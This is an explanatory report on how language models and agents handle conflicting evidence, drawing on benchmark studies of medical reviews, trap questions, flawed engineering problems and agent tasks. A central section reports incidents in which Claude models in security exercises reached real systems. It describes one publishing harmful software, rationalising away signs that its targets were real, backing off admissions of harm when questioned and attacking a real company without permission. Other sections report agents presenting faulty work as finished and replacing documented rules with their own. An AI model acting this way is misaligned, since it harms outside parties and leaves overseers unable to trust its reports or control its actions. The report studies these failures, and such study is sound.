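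The low scores seem to cover only the conflicting half of each test set. Chen and colleagues describe each set as half conflicting and half not, so a program that never withheld an answer would score 50% on the full set, not the 13.6% reported. On the conflicting half alone, a program that always withheld its answer would score 100%. But the versions trained on more natural conflicts did not withhold every answer, since they scored about 60% on ordinary questions, where always withholding would have scored about 48%.

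Liu and colleagues' experiment with Phi-3 supports the same conclusion, since training on altered passages made the model worse at handling natural conflicts. Both results concern what systems learn in training. A large model not trained on altered passages might treat planted and natural conflicts more similarly, but a tester would have to check this.

Test sets that use natural conflicts often lack definite correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) compares several earlier test sets. ClashEval alters a value in a single document, sometimes one about a drug, to create a conflict with what the model learned in training. ConflictBank, a large set by Su and colleagues, also uses artificial contradictions. ConflictingQA uses real online sources that argue for and against a claim, but its 238 questions are contentious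 and have no definite answer.

### When medical studies disagree

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a test that includes natural disagreement between studies and has an answer key. Its 284 questions come from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation. In a systematic review, experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and combine their results. Each test question asks whether a medical outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The model reads the studies that the reviewers used, or their abstracts, and chooses "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

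The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions. Three clinicians who each answered 20 questions from the same material averaged 72%. The model was not far behind them, but they were working quickly. They spent about ten minutes on each question, whereas a full review takes 67 weeks on average.

Models were more accurate when more of the studies agreed with the review. But this doesn't prove that conflict caused the errors, partly because DeepSeek V3 judged which studies agreed. It answered each question using one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's. A study that DeepSeek V3 misread could count as disagreeing, and other models may have misread it in the same way. Two clinicians repeated part of this work and reached the same judgement as DeepSeek V3 74% of the time.

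Some questions rest on a single study, and no model reached 60% accuracy on them. One asked whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The only trial reported a significant improvement with the drug and a smaller, non-significant one with a placebo. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two improvements and found no difference between them. DeepSeek V3 repeated the trial's conclusion, and all 24 models got the question wrong.

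A model could also be marked wrong for reporting a conflict. Another question asked whether drains affect the formation of fluid-filled cysts after surgery. One trial reported more complications with drains but less free fluid on ultrasound, and a second trial found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 accurately described the evidence as conflicting and chose "uncertain effect", but the evidence supported a more useful answer. The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference, so the expected answer was "no difference".

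Far more often, models failed to express uncertainty when they should have. Every model did badly on questions whose right answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose "no difference" instead. In a trial of daily Covid testing in schools, the rate of infection with symptoms was 0.96 times the rate under self-isolation, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.22. The data were compatible with anything from a quarter fewer of these infections to about a fifth more. Many test results for staff were also missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". Polzak and colleagues call this tendency overconfidence, but they inferred it from the models' choices and did not measure confidence directly.

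The researchers also shuffled the order of the studies for five models. All five became less accurate, by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Shuffling could still have changed particular answers, because a model that switched from right to wrong on ten questions and from wrong to right on ten others would have the same accuracy as before.

### Facts that a model knows but does not use

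A model can answer a question wrongly even though it has learned the facts needed to answer it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test called TrapQA to distinguish this failure from a lack of knowledge. In the larger of its two parts, each question gives the model a description that fits two scientists, then a fact that rules one out. For example, the description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact that this physicist did not formulate special relativity would rule out Einstein.

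The researchers asked the models 2,925 such questions, first without any documents and then with profiles of both scientists in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong person.

| Model | Names only, less reasoning | Names only, more reasoning | With profiles, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
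| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 0% |

The researchers also asked about the deciding facts directly, in two separate questions per item. With less reasoning, Claude answered both correctly for 76% of the items, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Claude would have scored full marks on an ordinary test of these facts. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, which is encouraging for systems that look things up, as long as the documents they find agree.

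Hu and colleagues suggest that strong associations from training override the deciding fact. They could not inspect the models' training data, and their test contradicted a simple version of this idea, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

The errors were also hard to detect from signs of uncertainty. Semantic entropy had a discrimination score of only 0.53 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while a checker that compared the answers with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99. This is some of the more direct evidence that errors over competing facts can be shared, but it comes from one small model.

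The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday choices in which a tempting option breaks a condition stated in the prompt. In one, an employee has to give payroll proof of a mistaken toll charge. Payroll scans receipts, but the toll agency will not refund the charge without the original receipt. The employee should give payroll a copy, but a model chose the original. DeepSeek got 182 of the 500 questions wrong, Claude 81, GPT-5.2 44 and Gemini 18.

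At least one of the four models failed on 211 questions, or 42%. DeepSeek failed on 182 of these and the other three models added only 29, so the 42% is a poor measure of how often a typical model fails. If the four models had made their errors independently, at least one would have failed on about 266 questions. They tended to fail on the same questions, so asking a second model would catch fewer errors than you would expect from their separate scores.

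In these scenarios, the prompt supports only one answer, but what the model learned in training favours the other. This is closer to a context-memory conflict than to a conflict between documents. All 500 scenarios are designed to mislead the models, so the error rates do not show how often they would fail similar questions that were not misleading. They also do not show whether the models would have expressed doubt, because the scenarios allow only two answers.

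### The same problem with and without the contradiction

To find out whether a contradiction caused a failure, a tester needs a version of the same problem without the contradiction. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for this purpose. Each pair has a consistent version and a version in which one changed figure or assumption makes the situation physically impossible.

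In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads make the left end of the beam rise by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading in the consistent version matches this, while the one in the flawed version is 2.84 mm downwards. Other flawed problems describe a beam under more load than it can carry, or a turbine disk spinning faster than its burst speed.

Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent methods and confirmed that the flawed versions were impossible. In late September 2026, they gave both versions to 14 models. The prompt asked for a solution without mentioning possible flaws, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. The table shows results for eight of the models.

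| Model | Valid versions solved, of 30 | Flawed versions rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

A tester who used only the valid versions would have ranked Claude Opus 4.8 well above GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed versions, while Opus 4.8 rejected only seven. Opus 4.8 could solve the valid versions of 25 problems but rejected the flawed versions of only five of them, so lack of skill does not explain most of its failures.

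Models that solved more of a separate set of 25 valid problems also tended to reject more flawed problems, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the same order on both). But five models with middling scores on the valid set (13 to 19 solved) rejected anywhere from 3 to 28 of the flawed problems.

The valid versions also show when a model rejects problems indiscriminately. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and the only stated reason each time was the difficulty of calculating by hand. Without the valid versions, its 10 rejections would have looked like partial success.

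Few of the other experiments allow such a comparison. Pham and Tran's test does, because only the supplied facts change. The direct questions that Hu and colleagues asked about scientists serve a similar purpose. MedEvidence has no version of its questions without the disagreement, so it can't separate the difficulty of the conflict from that of the medicine.

### Noticing a contradiction and reporting it

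Yang and Wang also examined what the models wrote when they failed to reject a flawed problem. Two language models, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, read 232 such replies without knowing which model had written each, and gave every reply one of four labels:

- Noted: the reply points out the contradiction but still reports the problem as solved.
- Misjudged: the reply includes a check that should have revealed the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion from it.
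- Adopted: the reply uses the false figure as if it were true.
- Silent: the reply never touches the false figure.

A third model settled disagreements between the two raters. The raters often confused "adopted" with "silent", so the researchers merged those labels into "unexamined" after seeing the results. The raters then agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but no human expert checked the labels.

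Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems, but all 12 replies mentioned the contradiction. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version of the problem. On the beam problem, for instance, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the other figures, ignored the reading, calculated how far the end would lift and reported "solved".

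An engineer who read that reply carefully would learn about the conflict, but software that read only the status would receive "solved" and a set of numbers. In five of the 11 replies, the field for giving a reason was empty, and the correction appeared only in the surrounding text. The correction was also a guess, because the gauge might have been right and one of the loads wrong.

Older and smaller models more often missed the flaw altogether. Sonnet 5 misjudged 14 of the 30 flawed problems, and Haiku 4.5 left 21 unexamined. In one reply, Sonnet 5 treated the false gauge reading as confirmation that the end of the beam had stayed down. Opus 4.8 noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of those it still gave numbers for an impossible situation.

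The stronger models were less careful with easier problems. Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of standard, single-topic problems, in which one problem in each pair had a flaw such as missing or contradictory data. The seven models that did best on the harder problems each answered all 20 flawed ones. They failed to reject the problem in 43 of the 140 replies, and 25 of those 43 never examined the flaw. Even GPT-6-Astra, which had caught all 30 flaws in the harder problems, rejected only 16 of these 20. The two sets had different types of flaws, so it's unclear whether the models checked less because the problems looked routine.

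### How a hint changes the score

The original prompt did not include a warning that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang first added one for nine of the pairs. The new prompt instructed the models to check for contradictory or impossible data, and it replaced "cannot solve" with the status "flawed". Every model that had missed any of these nine flaws caught more of them. Opus 4.8 went from one to nine and Opus 5 from three to nine. But five models rejected more valid problems than before, and the number of pairs for which GPT-5.5 handled both versions correctly fell from seven to four.

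The researchers later tested the answer form alone by removing the instruction to check. The form still included "flawed" as a status option and fields for the type of defect and a reason. They collected new answers to the original prompt at the same time, so that any change in the models over time would affect both sets.

| Model | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both versions handled correctly |
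|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new form gave models a better way to report flaws, but it probably also prompted some of them to check for flaws. In the first round, Opus 4.8 did not mention the contradiction in 15 of its 23 misses, but with the new form it rejected all 30 flawed problems.

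The form of a test can therefore reveal that a problem may be flawed, even without an explicit warning. If a tester had used only the new form, Opus 4.8 would have scored perfectly on flawed problems, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 10%. With the ordinary form, it failed on 70% of the same problems. The perfect score shows how the model behaves when the form suggests that something may be wrong, but most users ask questions without that suggestion. Xu found a similar effect when a list of verdicts included "conflicting".

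A hint does not always help this much. MedEvidence offered "uncertain effect" as an answer to every question, and models still avoided it. When Polzak and colleagues also told models to grade the quality of each study before answering, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. In *ConflictScore*'s experiment, instructions to hedge barely changed the scores.

Developers can use the hint in the product itself, and the score from the hinted test is then the right one to report. Whether they should use it depends on how common flawed problems are. With the ordinary form, Opus 4.8 solved 80% of valid problems and rejected 30% of flawed ones. With the new form, it solved 63% and rejected 100%. If 10 in 1,000 problems are flawed, it would handle about 795 correctly with the ordinary form and 637 with the new one. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the new form is better only when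 more than about 19% of problems are flawed. If missing a flaw is ten times as bad as failing to solve a valid problem, the threshold drops to about 2%.

These are rough figures, since each percentage comes from 30 problems. A loss of five solved problems could also be partly chance.

### Whether newer models do better

In Yang and Wang's first round, newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company. Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, compared with 3 for Sonnet 5.

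When the researchers repeated the test about a day later, only the Sonnet result held up, and that repeat covered fewer problems because they reached a usage limit. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but this time rejected only 12. Opus 4.8 rejected nine. The prompts and the listed model name had not changed, and Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems. The company may have changed the model behind the name, or Opus 5's behaviour may vary more than was apparent from the three earlier runs.

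GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 flawed problems, but each was given that test only once. Because Opus 5 dropped from 29 to 12, a single perfect run is weaker evidence than it looks. The 30 problems also come from only five designs, most of which Yang and Wang chose because Sonnet 5 had struggled with them.

Other experiments also show improvement, though not on every kind of conflict. GPT-5.5 made none of gpt-4.1-nano's errors in Nazzal's medical test. In TrapQA, longer reasoning cut the errors of Claude and DeepSeek on the scientist questions by about three quarters but made almost no difference for GPT-5.2. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Sol responded to the sources' track records but hardly at all to whether reports had independent origins. Independence is what matters for the haulier's two travel pages, and a model can reject every impossible beam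 without taking it into account.

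## When evidence builds up during a long task

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model all its evidence at once. But an agent on a long task finds evidence as it works, by searching, opening files and running programs, and what it finds depends on what it has already done. A tester therefore can't write out in advance everything the agent will have read by its two-hundredth step. An answer the agent settles on early can also affect how it interprets the evidence it finds later.

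Suppose the haulier's assistant is planning a day of deliveries. At step 3 it finds a travel page listing the bridge as open and plans a route over it. At step 40 it finds traffic data showing no lorries there and concludes that the road is quiet. At step 60 it reads a driver's post about turning back and assumes that the driver's lorry was too heavy. At step 90 a customer mentions a diversion, and the assistant assumes it is on another road. Each explanation is possible, but the assistant has now explained away three signs that the bridge may be closed to keep a conclusion that came from one page.

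Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference, because multiplying the odds in any order gives the same result. Suppose the starting odds are even, the travel page favours "open" by 4 to 1, and the three later signs are independent and each favour "closed" by 2 to 1. Together the three signs favour "closed" by 8 to 1, so the final odds are 8 to 4, or a 67% chance that the bridge is closed. An assistant that disregards contrary evidence after step 3 will still be 80% sure that the bridge is open. If it had found the three signs first and then disregarded the travel page, it would be 89% sure that the bridge is closed.

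A fixed scenario can easily miss this habit. If the tester puts all four items in one short prompt, the assistant has no half-finished route that depends on the answer. If the tester lets the assistant start from step 1, it may search for different things on each run and never see the same evidence twice. Three web pages in a fixed order already allowed 1,440 conflicts, and in a long task the assistant also chooses the pages and their order.

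### A simulation with a real internet connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines in detail the four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests after prompts told them they had no internet access. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computer. Signs that the prompt was wrong built up over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

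In the incident that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. By about its 70th, it had settled on a plan that required publishing harmful software on PyPI, a public software library, and it continued until action 1,881. It had good reason to think that the fictional company was simulated, but it also believed that everything it found online was simulated.

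The model's written reasoning shows how it dealt with signs that the internet was real. At action 81, it noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real site would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. After finding many real web domains, it described "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' automated scanners installed its software, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

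Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise such signs. It showed each tool output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the task, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question the other 27%.

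The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw each output without the preceding context and were answering a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. Some of the difference was justified. But even a strong starting belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. If the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, seven independent signs that each favoured "real" by 2 to 1 would shift the odds to 128 to 99 in favour of "real".

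However, the signs were not necessarily independent. A perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, just as one copied feed would produce two matching travel pages. A model that assumes such a replica can explain every realistic detail it finds, so more details of the same kind will never lead it to drop that assumption. It has to estimate how likely anyone is to build such a good replica for one exercise, or find a test that even a good replica would fail. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

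In a further experiment, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share was about 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software. Evidence that the internet was real built up throughout this period, so the evidence alone can't explain the decline.

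The length of the history doesn't fully explain it either. In very long tasks, the system periodically compacts the record of earlier work to make room for more. Acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first compaction, but jumped to about 40% after the second and then settled around 30%.

### Statements that changed and actions that did not

Anthropic then edited the transcript to see which evidence would affect the model. It went back to two points, one where Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to the plan. At each point, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real or signs that it was simulated, such as genuine or fake security certificates, and let the model continue from there several times.

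At the second point, signs that the model's target was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change its actions. It acted outside the intended test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it saw. In one run it wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and was proceeding regardless. A grader who read only the model's statements would have concluded that it responded well to the evidence.

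One much plainer notice did make the model abandon its original method of uploading the software in every run. The notice identified the destination as a "live host on the public internet" and ruled out a replica. In 22% of the runs with this notice, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead.

Reminders of the rules also worked, but their effect soon faded. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the message came last in its context, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. It never stopped without a reminder. A short test that puts the rule just before the model's decision would measure the 90% rate, but an agent in a long task may have received the rule hundreds of steps earlier.

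In the second incident, an unreleased research model did investigate. When its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, it spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real. Genuine security certificates suggested that it was, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model judged 31% of this evidence to be real and 38% to be simulated, while a separate copy judged 66% to be real. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

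When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, which provides some of the missing evidence on whether errors about conflicting evidence recur. If the replays were independent, five of them would all conclude "replica" only 24% of the time, so repeating the run would probably have shown that the question was unsettled, although a majority vote would usually have given the wrong answer.

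The research model later recognised the name of a real company, ruled it out of scope and stopped attacking it. This is weak evidence that the model's judgement worked, because in replays from the same point it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. That rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and rose to 100% when they inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real.

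Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in the third incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Adding a record of the company's years-old web registration only reduced the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's site from 69% to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A tester who varied only the signs that the company was real would have concluded that evidence had no effect on this model.

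The fourth incident, which Anthropic has assessed only briefly, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. None of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. It tried to abort seven more times during the run.

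### Error, rationalisation or indifference

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs only on their statements. A model's stated reasons can also mislead a reviewer who uses them to judge whether its actions are harmful.

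There is still a case for calling it an error. The prompts gave the models false information, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from August, accepts that the set-up contributed to what they did. Many training environments are simulations too, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original plan when a notice left no doubt.

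But a mistaken belief does not explain why the model's actions stayed the same after it began writing that the target might be real. A model could write "this might be real" and still assign that a low probability, but a person who saw a 10% chance of harming strangers' computers would normally stop to check.

The case for rationalisation is that the model seemed to adjust its reading of the evidence to suit the task. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then, with no new evidence, called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Saadat and Nemzer found that models change their answers when users challenge them, but this challenge gave the model a reason to be more careful,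 and it became less careful.

Other signs of rationalisation are weaker. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions than after others (13% against 17%), but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions included signs that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

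Indifference would mean that the model's choices depended little on which answer was true. On five occasions, it responded to signs that the situation was real by noting that its next step would work either way. But it was not considering a harmful action on any of those occasions, and complete indifference would not explain why the plain notice ended the original plan.

The research model also behaved differently when Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. From the point where it found that its target had shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The pressure to finish seems to have affected its behavior, and the effect was harder to undo once the model had started looking for other ways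 to continue.

All three explanations probably played a part, to different degrees in different models. Opus 4.7 was right about the facts of its target but wrong about whether it had permission. The research model checked the facts and misread them, then admitted at least some bias whenever the researchers asked about it. Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse as a simple error, because neither its checking nor its actions matched the doubts it expressed.

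These findings come from Anthropic, which built the models and used other language models to grade many of the results. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and employees. Two later METR publications do not independently check the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an August report by Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a report that METR published on 5 November as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

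### What the later simulation could measure

Before these incidents, Anthropic had tested its models extensively, but never in a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The Mythos 5 exercise had the mixed signs, but it may also have had an intended solution, because the model's plan could have been the right one inside a properly simulated network.

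Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the agent finds a connection. This is sensible advice for running a test safely, but instructions outside a test will sometimes be wrong. Developers therefore still need some isolated exercises that include a false statement, to see how a model responds when it discovers the error.

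Anthropic has since built a simulated version. A second model plays the part of the surrounding systems and people, and the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severe if the tested model took at least one seriously harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system. Anthropic reports these results from 150 runs:

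| Model | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic advises against reading too much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on how the second model runs each scenario. The second model also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be with a fixed scenario.

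The central weakness is that the environment is a simulation, so a model that calls it one is right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only in runs where they stated that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its severe runs, and in the rest it treated the computers as real but the people or companies as bots or actors. Some of these conclusions may have been based on good evidence, since a language model wrote all the "human" messages.

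The simulation therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly detects a test from one that would also mistake the real internet for a test. The first model might behave well outside the simulation and still get a bad score. A model that didn't notice the simulation might get a good score because it thought the harm was real. Connecting the exercise to real systems would tell the two kinds of model apart but would recreate the danger. Anthropic still considers it worrying when a model takes severe actions because it thinks they are simulated, since models can't reliably tell whether they are in a simulation.

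Transcripts from the real incidents avoid part of this problem, because the evidence in them came from the real internet. Anthropic gave several models the transcripts up to a key decision and let each take one more turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. On the research model's transcript, Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time but Opus 5 almost never did. How safe Opus 5 looked therefore depended on which conflict it was tested on. These tests are also limited because the models were often continuing another model's work and took only one turn.

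Training may reduce the bias. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, partly because of weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, a version trained on more such tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, compared with 4 for the released model. Both scores come from simulations, so they have the same weakness as other scenario tests.

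### Requirements that emerge during the work

Agents can mishandle accumulating evidence in ordinary work too. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the request as written will charge customers twice, while one that reads the logs can tell that the module must check for an earlier charge.

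The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each had five requirements that an agent could work out from the project's files, records or test runs. The first instruction covered at most two of them. After each failed submission, a simulated user described a problem the work had caused, such as a customer paying twice. The agent could submit up to four times.

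GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements on its first submission in 64% of tasks when the instruction stated them all, but in 11% with the partial instruction. All eight of the stronger models tested dropped by between 53 and 67 percentage points. They could do the work, so most of the drop came from failing to find or use the evidence in the project. A test that states every requirement would have measured only the higher scores.

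Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and gave each one main cause. In 72, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

| Main cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
| Ran a check that displayed the fault but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
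| Never ran the check that would have settled the question | 5 |

Of the other 28 attempts, 24 ended in a breakdown, such as repeating the same step endlessly, and four broke something that had worked. Small models accounted for 14 of the breakdowns. Without the 18 attempts by small models, mishandled evidence was the main cause in at least 68 of the remaining 82 failures, or 83%.

Not all 72 attempts involved conflicting evidence. In the last row of the table, the agent never obtained the evidence it needed, and in the first row it may not have opened the file that documented the rule. The 21 attempts in the second row are the clearest examples of conflict, because the agent's own check had displayed the fault. Even in those attempts, the study did not record how confident the agents were, although they submitted faulty work as finished, which is close to giving a confident answer.

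One experiment suggests that committing to a plan early can make results worse. The researchers had three models write a complete plan before starting work. The average share of requirements met on the first submission fell from 69% to 55% for Kimi-K3 and from 66% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but rose from 42% to 46% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents often stopped exploring too soon, wrote an incomplete plan and then carried it out.

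Feedback helped, but often only with the problem the user had described. Agents using the stronger models fixed 45% of reported requirements in the next submission and another 15% in the one after. They left 40% unfixed in both, although the same models had met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated them directly.

### Experiments that agents run and then ignore

Scientists need to change their minds when a result contradicts what they expected. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a series of videos in which a YouTuber asked chatbots what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and released one end. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok predicted that the loose end would drop. He then showed them the pen staying level in his other hand, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected". These videos are only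 anecdotes, but larger experiments have found similar behaviour in agents.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a fixed procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution, required the agent to form and test ideas. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b, so the results do not describe the newest models.

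The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label every step in a set of transcripts as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or another kind of reasoning. Science News reports 619 labelled tasks. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent obtained at least one result and continued without using it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief.

Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of transcripts. That percentage covers all transcripts, including any in which no contrary evidence appeared, so it does not show how often agents changed their minds when they should have. Science News nonetheless presents it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models tested, so its tendencies could have affected both the reasoning and the labels.

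Ignoring evidence was not always a sign of failure. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of transcripts for tasks with a fixed procedure, compared with 60% for tasks that required testing ideas, yet they generally did better on the fixed-procedure tasks. An agent following a known procedure may not need to discuss each result, but failing to do so does more harm when the agent should use the result to decide what to do next.

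Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents with steps from earlier runs already in their history. In the domains with fixed procedures, steps from failed runs had little effect on success, so a bad start does not always make an agent fail. In the harder domains, steps from successful runs helped only when they made up nearly the whole solution, so an agent could start with a sound approach and still fail.

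Final answers can hide these problems. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence for the right answer from data-analysis tasks, and the Claude agents it tested still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing but often kept their answers, and they often did so even when the researchers reversed the evidence. Shuffling the data without changing its meaning left 98% of answers the same, as did rerunning the task, so chance does not explain how the agents responded to the other changes. The Claude results come from two small sets of tasks, one of 18 and one of four, with each task run three times.

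## Tests that change the evidence, and checks on answers in use

If an answer stays the same when its evidence is reversed, as the Claude agents' answers often did, it can't have depended much on that evidence. A developer can test the haulier's assistant for this by keeping the question fixed, changing the sources, and checking whether the answer and its confidence change as they should.

### A family of bridge tests

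In the starting item, a notice from the highway authority lists the bridge as closed and two travel pages list it as open. Nothing shows whether the pages share a source. The other items in the family change the sources in known ways. The table gives the chance that the bridge is closed in each version. It assumes, as before, even starting odds, travel pages that are right 80% of the time and an authority that is right 95% of the time. The last column gives the estimates of a model that only counts sources, so one "closed" out of three becomes a 33% chance of closure.

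| Version | Chance the bridge is closed | Source-counting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting item | 76% | 33% |
| Notice lists the bridge as open (conflict-free twin) | 1% | 0% |
| No notice | 14% | 0% |
| Order of documents reversed | 76% | 33% |
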